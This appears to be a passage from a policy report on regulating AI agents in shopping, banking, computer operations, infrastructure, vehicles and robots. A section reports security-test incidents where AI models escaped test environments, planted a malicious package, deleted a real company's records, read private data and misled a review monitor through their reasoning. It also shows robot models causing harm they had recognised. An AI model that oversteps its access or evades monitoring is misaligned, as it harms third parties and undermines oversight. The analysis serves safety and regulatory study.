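The CMA worries that a company could design an agent to increase its own sales at the user's expense. It also expects people to find delegated purchases harder to scrutinise. Another concern is collusion between agents that set prices. If several airlines' agents each learn that undercutting a rival only starts a price war, fares could stay high even though nobody has agreed to fix them.

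Consumer law applies whether a person or an agent deals with the customer, and the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual turnover for breaking it. Under the CMA's guidance, businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent if this might affect a decision to buy, and must not exaggerate what the agent can do. They should also design the agent to respect customers' statutory rights, have people regularly review its performance, and fix problems quickly.

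The guidance works well for a shop's refund agent. If the agent wrongly told customers they could not return faulty goods, the shop would be breaking the law just as if an employee had said it. A company that sells a personal shopping agent is also a trader and must not mislead its users. But the four duties would not clearly stop the company from sending users to whichever hotel pays it the highest commission, provided it disclosed this somewhere in its terms.

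### Positions in the United States and the European Union

US federal banking agencies left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, so much of the regulation that applies to them comes from older rules. One, Regulation E, limits what consumers lose when someone makes an unauthorised electronic transfer. It generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave access to the account, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A user who gives an agent a bank login could therefore have trouble recovering money the agent wastes. The rule was written with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to software.

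FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond their authority and that their decisions can be hard to audit. It suggested that firms track what agents do and limit what they can access. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that US banks such as JPMorgan were using agents for back-office work, while British banks led their European rivals in testing them with customers. It attributes the British lead partly to the FCA's testing programmes.

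The Star also reports uncertainty over how the EU AI Act would treat agents in finance. According to Reed Smith, the Act's official help desk has since confirmed that the Act classifies agents much like other AI systems. Credit scoring therefore remains a high-risk use. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may also apply to the design of agents, though the European Commission calls its thinking preliminary. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told investment firms in 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether made by people or AI tools. This is close to the FCA's position, but it offers little guidance when the agent belongs to the customer.

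### How an agent can prove its authority

To accept an agent's order safely, a shop or bank needs to verify who the user is, which agent is acting and what the user has allowed it to do. A password cannot reliably show any of this once the user has shared it with software.

As Addleshaw Goddard describes it, the Mills Review, a study for the FCA, identifies three separate needs: a digital identity for people, a verifiable "Agent ID" for agents, and a way for users to grant limited authority that they can revoke. The review does not propose an approach to digital identity, and it recognises that the UK does not currently define an agent's identity. Companies are creating their own standards, and the review warns that these may not work together.

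NIST is researching the same problem and, in a February 2026 concept paper, considers how to adapt existing standards for identity and delegated access to agents. One of these is OAuth, which already lets people connect a calendar to another app without revealing their password. The app receives a token that allows only certain actions and that the user can cancel later. For payments, a general permission to spend money would be nearly useless, so the token would also need to specify details such as the amount, the recipient and an expiry date.

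Payment companies began to build such limits into their systems in 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called *mandates*. Under its original design, the holiday booking would work like this:

1. The user digitally signs an *intent mandate* that sets out the destination, the £2,000 limit and an expiry date.
2. The agent finds a flight and a hotel, and the seller signs a *cart mandate* listing exactly what it will supply and at what price.
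3. If the user is available, they check the cart and sign it too. If not, the agent relies on the intent mandate.
4. A *payment mandate* tells the bank and card network that an agent is involved and whether a person was present.

Altering a signed mandate invalidates the signature, so the mandate provides good evidence in a dispute. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, is simpler. It lets an agent pay with a token that works only for a particular seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed messages to help a shop distinguish a recognised agent from a malicious bot.

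These protocols are much safer than giving an agent a card number. If the holiday agent followed planted text and tried to send £5,000 to a stranger, the payment would fail. But an agent can still make a bad choice when every mandate is validly signed. For example, a fake review could lead it to pay £1,900 for a terrible hotel.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: can a website refuse an agent?

A website that can recognise agents can also block them, but it is not yet clear how far US law supports this. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. The dispute was largely about identification. A browser normally sends each website a *user-agent string*, a short text that describes the browser. Comet's string did not reveal when the agent was active, so Amazon could not easily block it.

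In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a similar California law. Both laws require a person to have "accessed" a computer without permission, and the court decided that the agent is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

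This conclusion depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and is the only part that contacts Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable if it had more control over the agent. A court could well rule differently on an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts the shop from there.

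Smith also pointed out that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. Amazon's evidence of harm was weak as well. Amazon argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court considered this more abstract than the harms in earlier cases and was unsure how far customers who had chosen to use the agent would hold it responsible.

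The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the group's complaint that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for what its agent does. The complaint is partly true, but the court expressly limited its decision to these two laws and did not rule on other claims, such as negligence. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

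Amazon has turned to contract law, after the Ninth Circuit noted that it could still regulate access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. The Perplexity case is back in the district court and remains undecided.

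Amazon has legitimate reasons, including security, to want to know when an agent is using its site. It also has a commercial reason to keep rivals' agents out, since it sells its own AI shopping tools and complains that other agents bypass its personalised pages. China's notice on phones gives app developers a veto over agents. In the United States, Amazon can try to give itself a similar veto through its terms, but the court's decision makes it harder to treat a customer's agent as a hacker.

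### Limits, delays, disclosure and loyalty

Agents need a limit on total spending as well as on each payment. An agent with a £50 limit per purchase and no overall limit could spend £5,000 in 100 purchases. The bank, card network or wallet provider should enforce both limits, and only the user should be able to raise them. Regulators could require low default limits, with separate consent for the first payment to a new recipient. Users would get fewer approval requests than if they had to confirm every purchase, and people stop reading requests when there are too many.

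A cooling-off period gives users time to notice an agent's mistake, and it is fairer before payment than after. Extending the 14-day right to cancel a purchase to flights and hotels would pass the cost of bad agents to sellers, and agents could abuse it by booking ten hotels and cancelling nine. A bank could instead hold a large transfer to a new recipient for 24 hours and notify the user, who could cancel it without anybody having to return the money. A delay would not suit concert tickets that sell out in minutes or share trades when prices are moving quickly, so low spending limits are the better protection there.

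The CMA already expects sellers to disclose their AI agents when this might affect a customer's decision. Personal agents should also identify themselves to shops and banks, which otherwise cannot check an agent's authority or adapt their fraud checks. A signed identity is much better for this than a user-agent string, which any program can fake. The main objection is that shops could use the information to block agents or charge their users more. This is a serious risk with a shop as large as Amazon, and competition authorities would need to watch for it. But letting agents hide is a poor solution, because it would help fraudsters at least as much as shoppers.

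A *duty of loyalty* would require an agent's provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own and those of sellers. Many human agents and advisers already owe such a duty to their clients. For a shopping agent, it would mean that commissions could not influence the choice of product, even if the provider disclosed them. A regulator could test this by giving the agent the same request many times and changing only which seller pays commission. If the agent tended to recommend whichever seller paid, the provider would be in breach. The test is harder to apply when the provider also owns a shop, because it can favour its own products while appearing to choose them for quality or fast delivery.

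Loyalty also needs limits to protect other people. The Australian agent got its user the gym classes but disadvantaged someone else on the waiting list. The duty should therefore cover only actions that the user could lawfully take in person and that the website allows its customers to take. If a class is full, the agent should tell its user and offer to join the waiting list.

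## What rules suit agents that operate computers and critical infrastructure?

No single number can limit an agent that runs a company's computers the way a bank's spending cap limits a shopping agent. The best substitute is a set of narrow permissions that the system enforces outside the model. The agent should have access only to the machines its current task needs, only while the task lasts, and never to the backups. For power stations, waterworks and factories, official guidance also distinguishes AI that advises an operator from AI that controls equipment. Nearly all of this guidance is voluntary.

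### Why a computer account is so powerful

Suppose a company wants an agent to keep its servers up to date. It could give the agent three fixed tools for listing the servers, installing an approved update and restarting a machine. An engineer would need only an afternoon to work out the worst result of using each tool. If the company instead gave the agent an administrator's account, the agent could also delete files, create users, switch off security software and write new programs. Its action space would cover every system the account can reach, plus any other system whose password someone has left on a server.

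*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five foreign partners, includes a scenario of this kind. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. Because the company gave it write access to the whole file system, the agent does both, which may destroy evidence of a break-in. An agent with only the three fixed tools could not have deleted the logs.

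Fixed tools limit how an agent can respond to problems that nobody foresaw. If an update fails in an unexpected way, the agent with three tools can only restart the machine and call someone. Companies grant broad accounts because they want the agent to deal with such problems.

### Five ways to limit the damage

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, limits the damage the agent can do. The agencies give the example of a calendar agent that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Narrowing its access would not make it less useful. Permissions are harder to choose for a computer-use agent because its tasks vary, so the company has to set them for each task.

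Giving each agent its own account limits the damage from a stolen login. If five agents share a login, a thief who steals it can do whatever any of the five can do, and the company cannot cancel it without stopping all five. Separate accounts also let investigators see which agent acted.

Expiring credentials limit how long a thief can use them. An update job that runs for ten minutes a night needs its login for less than 1% of the day, but a thief could use a permanent login at any time. The agencies recommend that credentials expire when the job ends and that the agent's permissions be checked again at every request. Neither measure does much to limit the harm an agent can do during those ten minutes.

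An isolated test environment is a copy of the real system with no connection to it, so an agent's early mistakes there do little harm. This protection depends on the isolation, which companies often assume without checking.

Backups cannot undo data theft, but they help with other damage after all other safeguards have failed, provided the agent cannot delete them and someone has practised restoring them. A company that has never tried may discover during an emergency that the copy is incomplete.

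### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. Six of their agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued the guidance on 1 May 2026. They sort the risks of agents into five kinds and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

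| Kind of risk | What goes wrong in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments in the agent's name. |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An intruder uses them to reach customer accounts, then moves on to billing and refunds. |
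| Behaviour | The update agent deletes the firewall logs. |
| Structural | Connected agents keep handing the same work to one another until the system overloads. They then accept each other's invented results as true. |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment or change a record wrongly, and scattered logs do not show which of them caused the error. |

The categories overlap. The update agent is listed under behaviour, but it did what someone asked, and the simplest remedy is to remove its access to the logs. In the first three scenarios, narrower or more recently checked permissions would have prevented most of the damage, which is a good reason to address access before the agent's character.

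The agencies' recommendations cover an agent from design to daily use. Developers should give each agent its own verifiable identity and test it against hostile inputs. Deployers should keep a list of approved tools, widen the agent's access gradually, and set it to stop and ask when it is uncertain. Once the agent is running, operators should monitor its internal steps as well as its results. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions or decide for itself when it needs human approval.

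This advice is sound, but the list is long and the agencies do not rank it. A small water company could not carry out half of it and would not know which items matter most. Some items are also weaker than others. The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against company policy, but in Anthropic's shop experiment, the agent acting as manager approved most requests for lenient treatment.

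### Low-risk tasks only?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This advice conflicts with existing practice, since the same introduction states that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

Other parts of the guidance are also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the low-risk rule. ASD's ACSC and its partners explain how to approve high-stakes actions and recommend temporary credentials for high-impact ones, measures that would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. In their conclusion, they give the milder advice to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks. In its summary announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) warned against broad or unrestricted access but did not mention the low-risk rule.

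The advice makes most sense as a starting point for each organisation, applied to tasks rather than sectors. An electricity company can let an agent sort maintenance reports without letting it control switches. Anthropic's figures on actual use are consistent with this, as automated health checks on computer systems scored high for autonomy and very low for risk. But the agencies do not list any low-risk tasks. They tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so each company must assess the risk of its own agent, as under Singapore's framework.

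### Agents as defenders

The main argument for giving agents riskier work is that attackers already use them. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a 30 November alert, reports numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. The agents make intrusions faster and let attackers try more targets. CISA responded by calling for quicker containment, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI followed a day later with a six-step programme for keeping essential services running.

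If an intruder's agent can spread through a network in minutes, an engineer who has to wake up and log in may respond too late. A defensive agent could disconnect an infected laptop immediately. Keeping agents away from every sensitive system would mean losing that advantage.

Defenders do not necessarily need agents with wide powers. CISA points out that these attacks exploit the same weaknesses as before, and it mostly urges ordinary measures: taking systems off the internet, installing updates promptly, using stronger logins and applying least privilege. A powerful defensive agent is also a target. An attacker who could not break into a hospital's records server might plant signs of an infection there and let the hospital's own agent disconnect it.

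A reasonable compromise is to let a defensive agent take a short list of containment steps that a person can quickly reverse, such as suspending a login or isolating an office computer for an hour. Only people should wipe a machine or disconnect one that patients or a power grid depend on. The company would need to draw up the list before an attack, because an agent cannot easily determine during one what depends on a server.

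### When test agents reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and had internet access. The instructions also did not state which systems Claude was allowed to target.

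The harm differed from case to case:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had almost the same name. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an outsider's system, then stopped when it worked out that the system was real.
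- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the stop command did not work. It then entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic found all of this by searching old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that when the company contacted the first affected organisations, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. At that point, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated.

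By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. In one experiment, it showed the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. The company found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide. These are Anthropic's conclusions about its own products, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

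Newer models did better in simulations of a similar test, but still did poorly. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models sometimes correctly concluded that it was fake.

### The rule that would have helped

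Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The most useful rule is therefore to block outgoing connections by default and test the block before every run. This takes little effort and doesn't require predicting how the model will reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out this rule for outside testers of the company's less restricted models, along with live monitoring that can end a run.

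It also told testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If the model finds an open connection, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to treat real websites as simulated. When researchers replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and in none once they added a note from the operator forbidding access. But the effect of written limits can fade quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next step, and in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. For agents that work for 10 hours or more, as these did, a written instruction is not an adequate substitute for closing the connection.

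One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning hidden, it would have flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm, so deployers are better off running the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

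The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the affair as a problem with the supply of test environments, since one partner built all four. That explains why the connections were open, but other incidents had other causes. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Preventing this kind of escape requires a second barrier behind the isolation. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 misused internet access that the testers had given it on purpose. That agent needed a list of permitted destinations and a monitor able to stop it.

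US agencies responded in October with voluntary guidance for developers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing test environments. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports ten further practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA, ranging from preparing for an incident to reporting one.

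Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use, because ordinary deployers do not ask their agents to attack anything and released models have safeguards that were removed for these tests. However, one of the errors could easily happen elsewhere. Opus 4.7 treated the real company as part of its task partly because it could reach the company's website. Many company networks have forgotten connections, and an agent that treats access as permission may use them.

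### Power, water and industrial plant

*Operational technology* is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the controllers that open valves in a waterworks. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of machine learning. It divides an industrial company's systems into levels, following a standard model.

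| Level | What it contains | Typical or possible uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 and 3 | Systems that supervise a process or a whole site | Predicting faults and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows and analyse plant data |

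Language models typically belong in the upper layers of an industrial system, away from the machinery. The agencies state that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can generate plausible but false information. The agencies also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

When an agent needs plant data, the agencies prefer that the plant send it out, so that the agent has no standing connection into the control network. An agent on the office network can then read yesterday's pump pressures, but an attacker who takes it over still has no route to the pumps. The company should also record a known good state it can restore the plant to, and be able to switch any process that uses AI back to conventional automation or manual control.

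### Why advice and control need different rules

CISA and its partners give the example of an advisory AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. They warn that the company could replace a part too early, which would waste money, but the company has plenty of time to question the prediction. It would have much less time if the system adjusted the generator directly. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements.

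False alarms do more harm when a model can shut down equipment than when it only advises an operator. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day, one of which reveals a real fault, and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. An operator who receives them as advice may tire of them and begin to ignore the model, but a model that can shut down equipment will stop healthy machines about 100 times a day.

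Advice can still cause accidents. An operator who trusts a pressure reading the AI invented may open the wrong valve, and one who relies on the system for years may forget how to run the plant without it. The agencies therefore want staff to check the AI's output against independent sensors and to keep their manual skills. Advice also becomes control in effect if software applies each recommendation automatically, or if the operator accepts them all unread. A regulator should treat automatic application as control, whatever the supplier calls it. When AI changes how equipment runs, the agencies recommend safety thresholds and points at which a person can intervene. The thresholds will be most reliable if a conventional controller enforces them and the AI cannot alter them.

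None of this is binding. The EU AI Act will impose duties on some safety components in critical infrastructure, but not until December 2027. In the United States, a coalition wants CISA to issue a binding directive on the federal government's own operational technology, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). Starks also reports that hackers attacked such technology in the water sector in summer 2026, and that federal agencies had not met existing security requirements. A directive on federal systems would not cover a city's water company, and the agencies' failure to meet existing requirements suggests that even binding rules need inspection. Regulators of power and water could start with two requirements that an inspector can test on site: no agent has a standing connection into the control network, and staff can run the plant with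 the AI switched off.

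## What rules suit agents that control vehicles and robots?

An agent that moves a vehicle or a robot should work only in conditions its maker has tested, and it needs a way to stop safely without relying on a person or the general AI model. The law on automated driving comes fairly close to this, after about ten years of international negotiation. The rules for robots are less developed, especially for those that take open-ended instructions or have to keep their balance.

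Physical actions leave little time for the safeguards that work on a computer. A bank can hold a transfer for a day, but a robot arm that hits someone has done the harm before any alert arrives. A car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres in the five seconds a person might need to read and answer a question. Switching the machine off isn't always safe. A car that stops suddenly in the fast lane may cause a crash, and a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. The designer therefore has to plan a safe way to stop, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder or putting down a load before the motors shut off.

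### How a general model moves a robot

Some robots use a general model as an agent that calls motion tools, much as an office agent calls a payment tool. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such robot arms in *Look Before You Jump In*. The model receives pictures from a main camera and a wrist camera, along with the gripper's position and the result of its last actions. It replies with up to three commands, such as to pick something up at a chosen point in the picture, rotate the gripper or refuse the task. After the arm moves, the model gets new pictures and chooses again.

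Other robots run a *vision-language-action model*, a general model that developers have trained further on demonstrations of robot tasks. It takes the same pictures and instructions but outputs low-level arm commands at every step, with no words. Its training contains no refusals, and the only way it can decline a task is to stay still. Safeguards that rely on the robot to object or ask a question will fail with these models.

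### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Chang and colleagues had 12 general models and eight vision-language-action models control a simulated robot arm. They drew on safety standards and insurance surveys to build 91 household scenes with a hazard, and added 12 similar scenes without one. In each hazardous scene, carrying out the instruction would cause harm, so the only safe response was not to do it. In one scene, the instruction was to close a microwave, but a cat sat in the path of the door.

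In a separate test, the researchers showed the general models the same scenes and asked whether the instruction was risky. The table compares six models' answers with their actions when they controlled the arm. In the remaining runs, the model failed at the task without causing harm.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
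| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

A regulator who tested these models with a questionnaire would learn almost nothing about how they behave when controlling a robot. GPT-6 Luna gave better answers than Gemini 4 Argon but caused harm more than twice as often. Qwen3-VL-235B looks safe only because it lacked the skill to finish most tasks.

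Harm was most common when the hazard was visible only in the picture. Across all 12 models, it occurred in 49.7% of those runs, compared with 25.2% when the original instruction made the danger clear, as in a request to put a knife on a baby. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. These thoughts are imperfect evidence of what the model had detected, because it wrote each one after choosing its actions.

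Claude Fable 5.2 more often noticed a danger but guarded against the wrong one. In one run, it put medicine next to a baby while taking care to keep the robot arm away from the baby. The general models as a group did worst in scenes with medicines and cleaning products, where they refused only 6.7% of the time and caused harm 61.1% of the time. A collision sensor would not help either, because setting a bottle on a table doesn't cause a collision.

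Reminding the general models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced the harm rate slightly, from 37.4% to 30.4%. Since most of the models recognised the hazards when asked, it seems worth having a separate model check each task before the arm moves. *HazardArena* (2026) tried a safety layer of this general kind on vision-language-action models, using pairs of scenes that need the same movements but differ in whether the task is safe. The safe scenes show whether the checker also blocks harmless tasks, since owners would switch off one that blocked everything. A check before the first movement can't deal with a cat that jumps onto the counter afterwards, so the robot also needs a separate monitor with its own sensors, like the one Grid Robotics adds.

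The vision-language-action models almost never stayed still when faced with a hazard. After the researchers trained three of them further on harmless demonstrations, the models completed more of the safe tasks but also did more harm. π0.5's harm rate, for example, rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A low accident rate may therefore mean only that a robot can't yet do its tasks well, so a regulator should require new safety tests after an upgrade that makes it more capable.

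These percentages are not estimates of how often a robot would hurt someone at home. Almost every scene contained a hazard, the general models that have a reasoning setting ran with that setting on low, and the simulator counted a dangerous arrangement of objects as harm, whether or not an injury would have followed. The test also leaves out many physical risks. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers a wider range in 66 scenarios, including excessive force, poor lighting and instructions hijacked by an outsider.

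### Limiting where a vehicle may drive itself

Carmakers avoid some of these problems by restricting where and when the system works. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer has to describe the domain's area, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city at up to 60 km/h, excluding snow. If it starts to snow, the car has to detect this and end the trip safely.

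The manufacturer then has to show that the car is safe enough inside that domain. It does so in a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. One claim might be that the robotaxi will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The manufacturer would explain how the car detects people and how quickly it brakes, and support this with results from simulations, a test track and real streets. It would also need evidence that the simulator is realistic, because results from an unrealistic one would prove very little about how the car behaves on real streets.

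A safety case suits a technology that changes quickly, since it does not tie companies to a particular sensor or test. But the company writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence, so the regulator needs engineers who can find hazards that the company missed.

### The UN rules are not all in force yet

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two documents on automated driving. They require safety cases, audited safety management, monitoring after launch and a data recorder in each vehicle. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

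One of the documents is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that belong to a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, not in about a month as UN News expected for the new rules.

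Neither document sets a maximum crash rate. The January draft of the global regulation, which Sidley quotes, requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The aim is reasonable, but it works poorly as a test because no company can prove that its cars will never cause a crash. In practice, approval will depend on how strictly each authority judges the safety case. China's delegate said that her country's own rules would add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the negotiations, *ADS* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

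### Approval in the UK, self-certification in the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar benchmark by requiring ministers to set safety principles that hold self-driving vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. If the car needs a person to take over, it must give them enough time, and they are not answerable for its driving until then. A vehicle with no such person on board needs a licensed operator. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services from spring 2026.

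The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and Sidley reported that, as of March 2026, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving. Rules differ from state to state. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced by Representative Bob Latta in February, would give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) clearer and wider powers and largely replace the state rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law, though the text may still influence what US regulators accept as credible evidence of safety. In October, NHTSA sent the UN's working group a list of possible chapters on topics such as safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

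### What the crash figures can support

Unlike almost every other use of AI, automated driving has a large record of real use to compare with human performance. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven through January of that year, with a human benchmark for the same areas. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

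The difference is too large to dismiss, even though Waymo was studying its own cars. But the benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so beating it does not show that a car matches the careful and competent driver in the UK's Act. The result also applies only to Waymo's system in the places where Waymo chose to drive, so it is little help in judging another company's cars, or Waymo's own in a snowy city. Death rates are even harder to compare, because human drivers in the United States travel almost 100 million miles per death.

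### Robots under the EU's machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide from the French workplace-risk body EUROGIP, says the new law addresses software, autonomous systems and AI, and gives the example of a camera system that detects people near a machine. The old directive applies to machines that reach the market before that date, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

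When the European Union removed machinery from the AI Act's direct product route in the Digital Omnibus, it told the Commission to add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer can follow the standards written for the AI Act, and its AI will be presumed to comply.

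Ståhl and Romani (2026), who work for Europe's trade union confederation, call this a two-year limbo in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose emergency brake never engages because its AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. In their example, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

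Critics of the move are right that a voluntary standard is a weak substitute for a legal duty to keep records. But the move need not delay protection for workers, because the AI Act's duties for products will not apply until 2 August 2028 either. The greater risk is that the Commission will miss the deadline, as it did with its guidelines on high-risk systems.

The forklift's brake clearly has a safety function. A general model that plans a warehouse robot's work is harder to classify, because its maker could say that the model is for automation and that a separate monitor keeps people safe. That argument should succeed only if the monitor can prevent every dangerous result of a bad plan. Chang and colleagues' medicine scenes suggest that a monitor that only prevents collisions could not do this.

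### Standards for robots that can fall over

Technical standards for robots were written for particular kinds of machine. BSI, the UK's standards body, notes that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, while ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. None of the three therefore fully covers a humanoid that carries boxes across a factory. According to IEEE (2025), an engineering association, most existing standards are designed for robots that are fixed in place or can stay upright without actively balancing.

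ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that must actively keep their balance and could become unstable without power. An emergency stop can't simply cut their power, as it can with many fixed robot arms. The draft was still with its committee in mid-2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

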